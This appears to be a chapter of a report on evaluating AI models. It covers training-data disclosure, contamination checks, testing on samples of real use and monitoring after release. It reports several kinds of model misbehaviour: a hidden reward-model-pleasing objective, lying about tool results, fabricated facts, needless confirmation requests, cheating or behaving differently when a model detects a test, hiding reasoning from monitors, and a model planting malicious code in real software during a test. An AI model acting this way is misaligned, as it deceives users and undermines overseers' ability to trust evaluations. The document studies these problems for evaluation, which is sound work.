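The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose about their main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 41 points, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may come from changes in the scoring, since 55 of the 100 criteria were new and some others had become stricter.

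Companies scored lowest on training data. Five indicators cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether an outside party has direct access to it, and whether someone could rebuild it from the description. Companies earned 15% of these points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. IBM earned all five, and without it the average would be about 8%. Companies averaged 31% on the indicators for how they acquired their data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

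Releasing a model's weights does little to change this. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models, but each earned only one of the five points for data properties, the one for size.

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Developers report the amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Small firms list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For data licensed from rightsholders, developers only have to confirm that such deals exist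 and tick whether they cover text, images or something else. They do not have to give the mix of sources or name individual works.

The list is little help to an evaluator who wants to know whether a 500-question test on a university's website was in the corpus. If the university's domain is listed, the developer scraped something from it, but perhaps only the staff pages. If it isn't, the domain may be among the other 90%, or a copy of the test may have come from a code-sharing site, a small public dataset or a purchased collection. The Commission wrote the template largely for people with legal claims, such as copyright holders, but even they can't use it to find out whether a particular work was included. The EU's AI Office will not check whether specific content went into a model. The notice recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped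 a given domain.

Developers must give the month in which they last collected training data, and this entry is more useful for testing than the others. The summary covers every stage of training, including post-training, so an accurate entry would be a safer starting point for dated tests than a pretraining cutoff.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only four such summaries by 20 January 2026, all from makers of smaller or more specialised models, and a similar document from Microsoft. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models earned an A for transparency. Microsoft's document earned a D, partly because it answered a question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining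 to personal information".

At the time, the AI Office could not penalise anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to developers to 24 August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Better enforcement should produce more summaries, but the evaluator could not tell from even a perfect one whether the 500 questions were in the corpus.

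### Searching a corpus for test items

Anyone who has the corpus can run a simple check, using a program to look for n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens) that appear in both the test and the corpus. Many checks set $n$ to 13, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Much shorter runs, such as "which of the following is the", match by accident, and much longer ones miss copies with small edits.

A single match is weak evidence of contamination, so some developers also measure how much of a test question matches the training data. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on a one-billion-parameter model trained on public datasets, uses a check adapted from Meta's Llama models. The check calculates the share of each question's tokens that lie inside a run of tokens also found in the training data. Questions under 20% count as clean, and those at 80% or more count as dirty.

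Suppose a page in the corpus contains a 50-token question with only token 31 changed. Tokens 1 to 30 and 32 to 50 still match. A check that counts matching runs of at least 13 tokens includes both runs, so the overlap is 49/50, or 98%, and the question is dirty. If the check requires runs of at least 20, the second run is one token too short, and the overlap falls to 30/50, or 60%, which is neither clean nor dirty. Now suppose the page differs at tokens 13, 26 and 39 instead. The longest matching run is 12 tokens, so the 13-token check gives an overlap of zero, although 47 of the 50 tokens match and any reader would recognise the question.

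Wang and colleagues applied the check to eight benchmarks and two sizes of model, using runs of 13 and of 20 tokens. The result was significant in only one of the 32 combinations, the larger model on DROP (a reading comprehension test) with runs of 13 tokens.

| DROP questions | Number | Average overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (under 20%) | 5,904 | 0.0% | 81.1 |
| Not clean (20% or more) | 3,632 | 90.5% | 84.2 |
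| Not dirty (under 80%) | 6,576 | 6.1% | 80.8 |
| Dirty (80% or more) | 2,960 | 97.5% | 85.5 |
| All | 9,536 | 34.5% | 82.3 |

The overlap averages 34.5% across all the questions because about a third of them match almost completely and most of the rest don't match at all.

To rule out luck, Wang and colleagues compared each group's score with the scores expected of random groups of the same size. They required a gap of more than two standard deviations in all four groups. This is easier to meet than four independent requirements, because the clean and not-clean groups are complements, so if one scores above average the other must score below. But the dirty group's score is 4.85 standard deviations above average, which is hard to explain by chance even in 32 attempts.

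Counting only clean questions lowers the headline DROP score slightly, from 82.3 to 81.1. The 4.4-point gap between clean and dirty questions is not necessarily due to memorization, since widely copied questions may also be easier. DROP also supplies a passage with each question, and training data can match the passage without revealing the answer.

Checking thousands of questions against trillions of tokens requires an index. The infini-gram system uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase therefore form one block in the list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. To find the block, the program checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle of the list, then repeats this on the remaining half. For four trillion tokens, about 42 halvings find the start of the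 block and another 42 find its end. The distance between the two is the number of occurrences.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extends this index to find long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the user the documents that contain them. It works for the Olmo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. A match shows that the model could have copied the text, but not that it did, because a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents.

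### Removing documents and training again

A researcher who has the whole corpus can also change it, train a new model and see what happens to the score. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this with public web collections. They first measured how closely each collection's vocabulary matched that of a benchmark:

$$\text{UCE} = -\sum_w Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

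Here $Q(w)$ is a word's share of the benchmark and $P(w)$ its share of the collection. The formula assigns 10 bits to a word that makes up one in 1,024 words of the collection, and 11 bits to a word half as common. It averages these values over the benchmark's words, so a lower average means a closer match. For models of 3.4 billion parameters trained on three collections, this average correctly predicted the order of the scores on all eight benchmarks compared.

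The collections also differ in other ways, so Kim and colleagues worked within one of them, DCLM. They kept the 20% of documents whose vocabulary best matched seven tests of science and common sense, and trained a smaller model on 70 billion tokens from those documents. In one matched comparison, this model averaged 4.13 points higher on the seven tests than a model trained on randomly chosen documents, and almost the same on four other tests. When they removed every document that a 13-word search had flagged and repeated the selection and training, the gain on the seven tests was still 3.40 points.

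This is probably the best evidence that outsiders need the training corpus. A developer can raise a score by several points without leaking a question, by choosing training text that resembles the test. A search for copied questions would miss most of that gain, and scores on newly written questions in the same style might well rise too. But Kim and colleagues used the tests themselves to choose the documents, so they treat the gains as an upper bound, and they did not study how much of the gain survives post-training.

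### An audit for a hidden objective

Access to training data can also help explain why a model behaves as it does. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The objective was to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during post-training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. The model also exploited the remaining flaws, which had appeared only in the documents, so it had learned something more general than how to exploit particular flaws.

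Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, probing the model with unusual prompts and examining its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked the weights as well as the training data, so its failure can't be attributed to the missing data alone, and one failure is weak evidence. The exercise also made searching the data unusually useful. A team that noticed chocolate in an odd recipe could search for it and find a document explaining the flaw. A real corpus is unlikely to describe a model's faults so plainly. Still, the result shows that training data can reveal how oddities that look unrelated from outside are connected, at least when a document states the connection.

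### Secrets, paraphrases and closed models

Developers have reasons to refuse. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A full list of documents would help the next claimant. The choice and mix of data is also a trade secret, which is why the Commission's template leaves the mix out, and some corpora include users' conversations, which a company should not publish. Advocates of openness reply that IBM earned every point on training data in the index, which shows that disclosure is possible. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and business-focused companies disclose far more than the others in the index. Its example is weaker evidence of how much disclosure would harm a company with a popular chatbot and several lawsuits.

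Privacy is a problem even if the public can only search the corpus. Someone who knows the first few words of a private letter could try one continuation after another, keep whichever produces a match, and recover the letter a word at a time.

Another objection is that searches for exact text miss paraphrases, as the 50-token example shows. Code is especially easy to disguise. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed item. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it trailed a rival method by 30 to 45 points on a measure of how high the true source ranks. This is a good objection to relying on exact matching, but it doesn't weaken the case for opening the data, because researchers need the text to find semantic duplicates,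 which pose the same problem in different words.

It is also unclear how far findings from open models apply to closed ones. HRM-Text has one billion parameters, and a much larger model may memorize far more from the same leaked page. Open models are still valuable for testing methods, because researchers know what was in the training data. They can test whether a technique detects leaks without access to the corpus, or train image models on filtered open data to learn what the missing pictures contributed. A buyer still cannot learn from these experiments whether a closed model was trained on a particular question.

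Even complete access to the training data would not reveal which skills a model had learned, because a model may learn to plan a proof from thousands of documents that contain no mention of planning. Kim and colleagues' vocabulary measure failed to rank collections correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. In post-training, a model also learns from rewards for its own attempts at tasks, so an archive of collected text would omit part of what it learned from.

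Retraining can answer some of these questions, but it quickly gets more expensive as models get larger. HRM-Text cost about $1,500 to train. IBM put the cost of the final pretraining run for its eight-billion-parameter Granite 3 at about $2 million, and a frontier model would cost far more. If the training data for the largest models were open, outsiders could search it but could rarely afford to run retraining experiments with it.

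### Letting a third party search

Developers could let evaluators search the training data without publishing it. In the simplest arrangement, an independent body holds the search index or works on the developer's premises. Evaluators send it their tests, and it returns the overlap for each question but none of the surrounding text. Limits on the number and type of queries would make it harder to reconstruct private documents. The transparency index already gives a point to companies that allow an outside party direct access to the training data. IBM and at most one other company earned it.

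The arrangement would also suit owners of private tests, because they could keep their questions from the developer. Each side could turn its 13-token runs into hashes, short codes that anyone can compute from a text but that do not directly reveal it, and the independent body would compare the codes. The body would still need to be trustworthy, because anyone holding the developer's codes could guess a phrase, compute its code and check whether it was among them. Comparing hashes would also miss paraphrases, since changing one word changes the code. To find those, the body would need to search the text itself.

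A harder problem is making sure the index is complete. A developer could leave out a purchased dataset or the last round of post-training, and a search for text in the omitted data would wrongly find nothing. Publishing a hash of the whole dataset before training would expose later changes to it, but would not prove that the model was trained on nothing else. An auditor could compare the dataset with the developer's training records, or look for model outputs that are inconsistent with the index. If the model, without searching the web, can recite a long, distinctive passage that is in neither the index nor the prompt, the index is probably incomplete.

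## The case for testing on samples of real use

Guarded questions and open training data both make a test score easier to trust. A third group of evaluators objects that a trustworthy score on the wrong questions is of little use. A law firm that wants a model to answer clients' emails needs to know how often the model will give bad advice, and a perfect score on last week's mathematics olympiad doesn't help the firm estimate that.

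These evaluators would test models on a sample of what people actually ask instead of a fixed task. A general-purpose model has no single job, but the users of each product built on it send a particular set of requests in any given month. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 of those requests at random, has the model answer them, and has an expert mark each answer as acceptable or not. The share of bad answers in the sample then estimates the share for the whole month, with the same Hoeffding margin of 4.3 percentage points as an ordinary test set of that size. The calculation doesn't involve the training data, and the questions don't need a single correct answer, because the expert judges only the answer the model gave.

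Sampling real use also weights each kind of question by how often users ask it. Suppose model A handles 90% of writing requests and 50% of maths requests well, while model B handles 80% and 70% well. If one writing benchmark and one maths benchmark count equally, B averages 75% and A averages 70%. But if 85% of real requests are for writing and the rest are for maths, A handles 84% of them well and B handles 78.5%.

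Companies may train on their users' conversations, so a new model may have already seen some of the requests in the sample. This does less harm than a leaked exam, because people ask many of the same things every month and a model that has learned to answer them should get credit for it. But the model's scores would still be too high on any requests it had seen that never come up again.

To get such a sample, evaluators have collected votes from people trying out models, commissioned tasks from working professionals, and replayed old conversations with a new model.

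### Votes on live prompts

Arena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena, collects requests and judgements together. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which model wrote it. The site then gives every model a rating $R$, chosen so that the formula below fits the votes as closely as possible:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

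In June 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Claude Fable 5 first in Arena's coding category with 1665 points, 98 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. Under Arena's rating formula, that gap means voters should prefer Fable 5 to Opus 4.7 about 64% of the time. Fable 5 ranked second of 131 models for images and fifth of 29 for documents, so rankings depend on the kind of request even within one site.

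Arena's prompts are new and nobody designed them to be hard, which is what advocates of real use want. But its visitors are self-selected, and many come to compare chatbots rather than to get work done. They also vote based on the qualities they can judge. They can tell which of two answers about tax law is clearer, but often can't tell which is right.

The best-known criticism comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, which reported that a few large developers could test many private variants of their models on Arena and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. It found that training on Arena data could raise performance on Arena-style prompts by up to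 112% in relative terms.

Arena's operators replied that their policy on testing before release was public and open to every developer, and that submitting more models gives a developer no unfair advantage. They also objected that the 112% figure came from a language model judging answers to a fixed set of prompts, not from human votes.

If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 8 points, the highest rating will be about 16 points too high on average, by luck. This is a minor problem as long as the site keeps collecting votes on the released model, because new votes remove the error. But if voters really do prefer the chosen variant, its rating will stay higher, and that may reflect a taste for friendly, well-formatted answers that customers elsewhere don't share. The criticism is therefore strongest where Arena's visitors differ from the people a buyer wants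 the model to serve.

### Tasks from working professionals

As Epoch AI describes it, OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks drawn from jobs. OpenAI took the sectors that contribute most to US GDP and chose the highest-earning, mainly digital occupations in each, 44 in all. The 1,320 tasks require real work products, such as spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field sees the task with two unlabelled results, one from the model and one from a human professional, and ranks the results.

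In the first GDPval results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% and GPT-4o came last with 12.4%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. By that December, Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Some published GDPval scores count ties in the model's favour and others don't, so readers have to check which kind they are comparing. But chance is very unlikely to explain the 23-point rise from Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.2, because even on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, Hoeffding's margin is only about nine points for each score.

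More recent results come from a variant of the test that compares models with each other rather than with professionals. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which includes models up to November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 has 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. Each score is uncertain by about 26 points, so their order means little. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 has 1830 points, which gives it a 45% chance of beating Opus 5.5 under the Arena formula. Gaps used to be wider. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* put Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2, a win rate of about 70%.

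An employer can't use the variant to judge whether the best model's spreadsheet is good enough to send to a client, because nobody compares that spreadsheet with a professional's. The variant also uses the 220 public tasks, which have been available since 2025, so models may have been trained on them, as with any published test.

GDPval is much closer to paid work than an exam is, but it samples occupations rather than the requests people make. It leaves out questions people ask a chatbot about a rash or a quarrel with a landlord. It also leaves out a nurse's quick question in the middle of a shift, unless a task writer thought of it.

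### Replaying old conversations

A developer with millions of past conversations doesn't have to guess what people ask. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by having it answer messages that users sent to the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

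1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in service. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a copy of the product's environment.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Write fixed instructions for a judge model on each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
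5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. A second reply would need a new message from the user, who is no longer there. In early experiments, longer simulations did not improve the estimates much.

OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and all conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of ordinary ChatGPT use.

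### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's existing method, which it calls "challenging prompts", reruns conversations that made earlier models misbehave. It covers only the nine categories of forbidden content for which a set of these conversations exists. Over three releases, that gives 27 cases, and in 13 of them the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts correctly predicted seven.

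The simulation clearly did better, but the comparison rests on few cases. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism, where the prompts produced no failures for any model and so could not detect a change. That is a real defect, but without extremism the gap is smaller, with the simulation right on nine of ten changes and the challenging prompts on seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and the challenging prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

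A developer could also skip the tests and assume that each rate will stay the same. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, OpenAI registered the prediction that the simulation would beat this assumption across all 20 categories. The prediction failed, as the simulation was closer in 11 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

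| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. The simulation forecast that the rate of this behavior would fall sixfold, but the real rate tripled. Being off by a factor of 21 is serious in a tool for release decisions, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now. But the simulation forecast the jump in lying about tools almost exactly, and anyone who assumed no change would have missed it.

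OpenAI argues that rates mostly stay similar from one model to the next, so "no change" is hard to beat, and that the simulation is better in the cases that matter. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation's forecast was closer in eight. This is weaker support than it looks, because the group includes only cases in which "no change" was wrong, and nobody knows before a release which cases those will be. A developer sees 20 forecasts, some of which predict a large change, and needs to know how often those predictions come true.

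OpenAI registered its first forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. In the new forecasts, the simulation's rate estimates beat those from challenging prompts with a p-value of 0.006. The team later found a mistake that had put the challenging prompts at a disadvantage. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and the paper says readers should not treat the result as confirmation.

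OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across all releases. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7. In its one real trial, the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, in a simulation of that release. But the team ran the audit afterwards, and the fault was fairly common, so the result is little evidence that the audit would catch rare ones.

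### An unfaithful copy or changed users?

A forecast can go wrong because users have changed what they ask, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. The team separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. Write $F$ for the forecast, based on GPT-5.2's conversations, $S$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own, and $P$ for its real rate. Then

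$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{P}$$

The ratio $F/S$ reflects only the change in conversations, since the model and the simulated environment are the same in both. The ratio $S/P$ reflects only the effect of simulating the environment. If the older conversations halve the rate and the simulated environment doubles it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by accident.

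The largest errors came from the environment, though most people would probably have guessed that users were the bigger problem. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the cause was software that generated replies differently from the real service, and says it has since fixed this. If that is right, the next forecasts should be much more accurate, and the fifth step of the method will test whether they are.

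Changes in use were small here partly because the models were closely related. Rates also changed while the same model was in service, and in the typical category they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. Replaying only the latest few weeks of conversations should therefore help.

The environment is hardest to copy when a model works as an agent. A programming agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. The simulating model gets the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some services.

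The team tried this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge model saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and a better judge might have noticed more differences. More reassuringly, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. The difficulty with tools looks like a solvable engineering problem, at least for programming, where much of the environment consists of files that a company can save.

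### Models that recognise a test

Models are also less able to detect that they are being tested when the test uses real conversations instead of written questions. Evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect a test or its habit of reasoning about whether it is in one, makes test results an unreliable guide to behavior in deployment. If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, adding more test questions only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

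Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, whether the tests were public or private and measured safety or skill. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The cues were often crude, such as exam-style wording or a request to save the answer as `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved homework or users trying the model out.

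These percentages measure what a model can work out when asked, not whether GPT-5.2 was thinking about tests while it worked. In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its written reasoning in 26.8% of cases, but most of these mentions came from a single dataset, where the rate was 44%. The rate was zero in programming and maths tests and 0.018% in real conversations.

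Newer models say far more often that they might be being tested. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models also went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

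The evidence conflicts on whether awareness changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used one environment that tempts models to cheat, and added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

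*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied made the right choice less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose raised its score, and telling it a false purpose lowered its score. This suggests that the lower scores in tests come more from models guessing wrongly what the tester wants than from knowing they are being tested.

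A model can also act recklessly because it believes nothing is real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the episode and found that the model often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would suffer, so the belief was at most part of the explanation.

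Evaluators can't simply subtract the effect of test awareness from a model's score, because awareness can make the model look better or worse. Developers don't always report which it did. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how those choices would have differed without that awareness.

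Replaying real conversations avoids much of this, because the opening of each one is real. Real conversations can also provide a baseline for other tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic, and treats a much higher rate in a test as a sign that the test is artificial. The two rates were about the same, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules.

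However, the reassuring figures for simulated conversations come from GPT-5.2, and newer models may notice more. The judge model also relies on the new model's written reasoning, particularly to tell a lie from a mistake, and written reasoning is becoming less complete. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular thoughts when told to. Even a perfectly realistic sample would not help the judge if the written reasoning no longer showed why the model acted as it did.

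### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures matter even if they almost never happen. A random sample is a poor way to look for them, and it is easy to work out how poor. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, an evaluator needs

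$$e^{-pn} \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, $n$ is about 30 million. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including a single case. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten cases daily.

By the same rule, an evaluator who checks 100,000 conversations and finds no failures can conclude only that the true failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000.

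These numbers hold only if the judge never errs. If it recognises only half of the failures, the evaluator needs 60 million conversations. If it also raises one false alarm per 100,000 conversations, someone will have to read about 600 false alarms to find three real cases. An audit for unknown problems also needs more than one example of a problem to detect it. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI assumed that its audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. After allowing for chance and for several new kinds at once, OpenAI could rule out only kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations.

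Evaluators can find rare failures with fewer samples by searching where failures are likely. Suppose 90% of the one-in-10-million failures occur in the 1% of conversations that mention topics such as weapons or self-harm. Within that 1%, the failure rate is 9 in a million, so about 330,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The evaluator can then multiply the rate by the group's share of traffic to estimate the overall rate. This requires knowing which conversations are dangerous, and it misses the remaining 10% of failures. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for later versions, but say developers still need tests that target rare disasters. Those tests have to be deliberately artificial, which raises the problem of evaluation awareness.

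### Old requests and new abilities

The conversations in a replay come from people who were using an older model. If the new model can do things the old one couldn't, people will soon ask for them, but the old logs contain few such requests. For example, nobody gave GPT-3.5 a week's programming work. This objection is stronger than OpenAI's results suggest, because each release they cover was a modest step from the last. OpenAI warns in the paper against treating the results as evidence about a sudden jump in abilities.

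After incidents with a new model that could work on tasks for a long time, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It concluded that useful tests should match real use in task length as well as subject. A developer can gather material for such tests by releasing a model to a small group first and replaying their conversations before wider release, and by monitoring use afterwards. A sample of real use can't include a new kind of use on its first day, but it can include it within weeks, whereas a fixed benchmark won't cover it until someone rewrites the benchmark.

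### Outsiders without the logs

The objection that only developers hold the conversations applies directly to models with secret training data. Outsiders who can't see what such a model was trained on can't see what people ask it either, so testing on real use still depends on data they don't have.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could substitute for private ones. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. They replayed about 100,000 of these with recent OpenAI models and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with those in OpenAI's logs. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. In related experiments by Williams and colleagues,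 forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that would misbehave more.

That is better than many would have expected from conversations two or three years old, most of which have no more than two user messages. Testing on WildChat even showed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate. The results were far worse for six categories more closely related to agentic work, such as false claims to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Since people increasingly use models as agents, this gap matters most, and it will widen until someone publishes newer conversations.

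Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge made the forecasts only a little worse on average, with the error on dishonesty and similar faults rising from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for one of these faults, presenting uncertain information as certain.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their logs with each other. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer the same 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. Everyday faults may predict dangerous ones, or Petri's overall scores may consist largely of everyday faults. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.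 The judge was also an OpenAI model, which may favour other OpenAI models.

All of this evidence depends on OpenAI having checked the public forecasts against its private logs. No other company has published such a check, so outsiders can't tell whether WildChat, which contains only conversations with OpenAI's older models, predicts anything about how people use Claude or Gemini. Developers could provide the check without releasing any conversations. An outside evaluator would write the judge's instructions, and the developer would run them on a random sample of its logs and share only the counts. The evaluator would have to trust that the sample was random, and would need a say in what it covers. A hospital or a bank would learn little from a sample like OpenAI's, which leaves out business customers.

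## The case for relying on monitoring after release

A fourth group of evaluators expects every test before release to miss something, so it wants the organizations that deploy a model and the companies that run it to put most of their effort into monitoring it in use. A hospital that puts a chatbot on its website has no access to the model's training data, but it can see what patients ask and what the chatbot answers. The company that runs the model can see this for all its customers, within the limits of its privacy rules.

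One reason to rely on monitoring after release is that the product keeps changing. Between one model and the next, a provider may rewrite the standing instructions, adjust default settings and replace serving software many times. Ten settings that can each be on or off allow 1,024 versions of the product, and nobody runs a full set of tests on every one. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation replays old conversations, which tests real requests but only on a copy of the product, and the largest forecasting errors came from flaws in that copy. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a system that passes a test once may fail it later.

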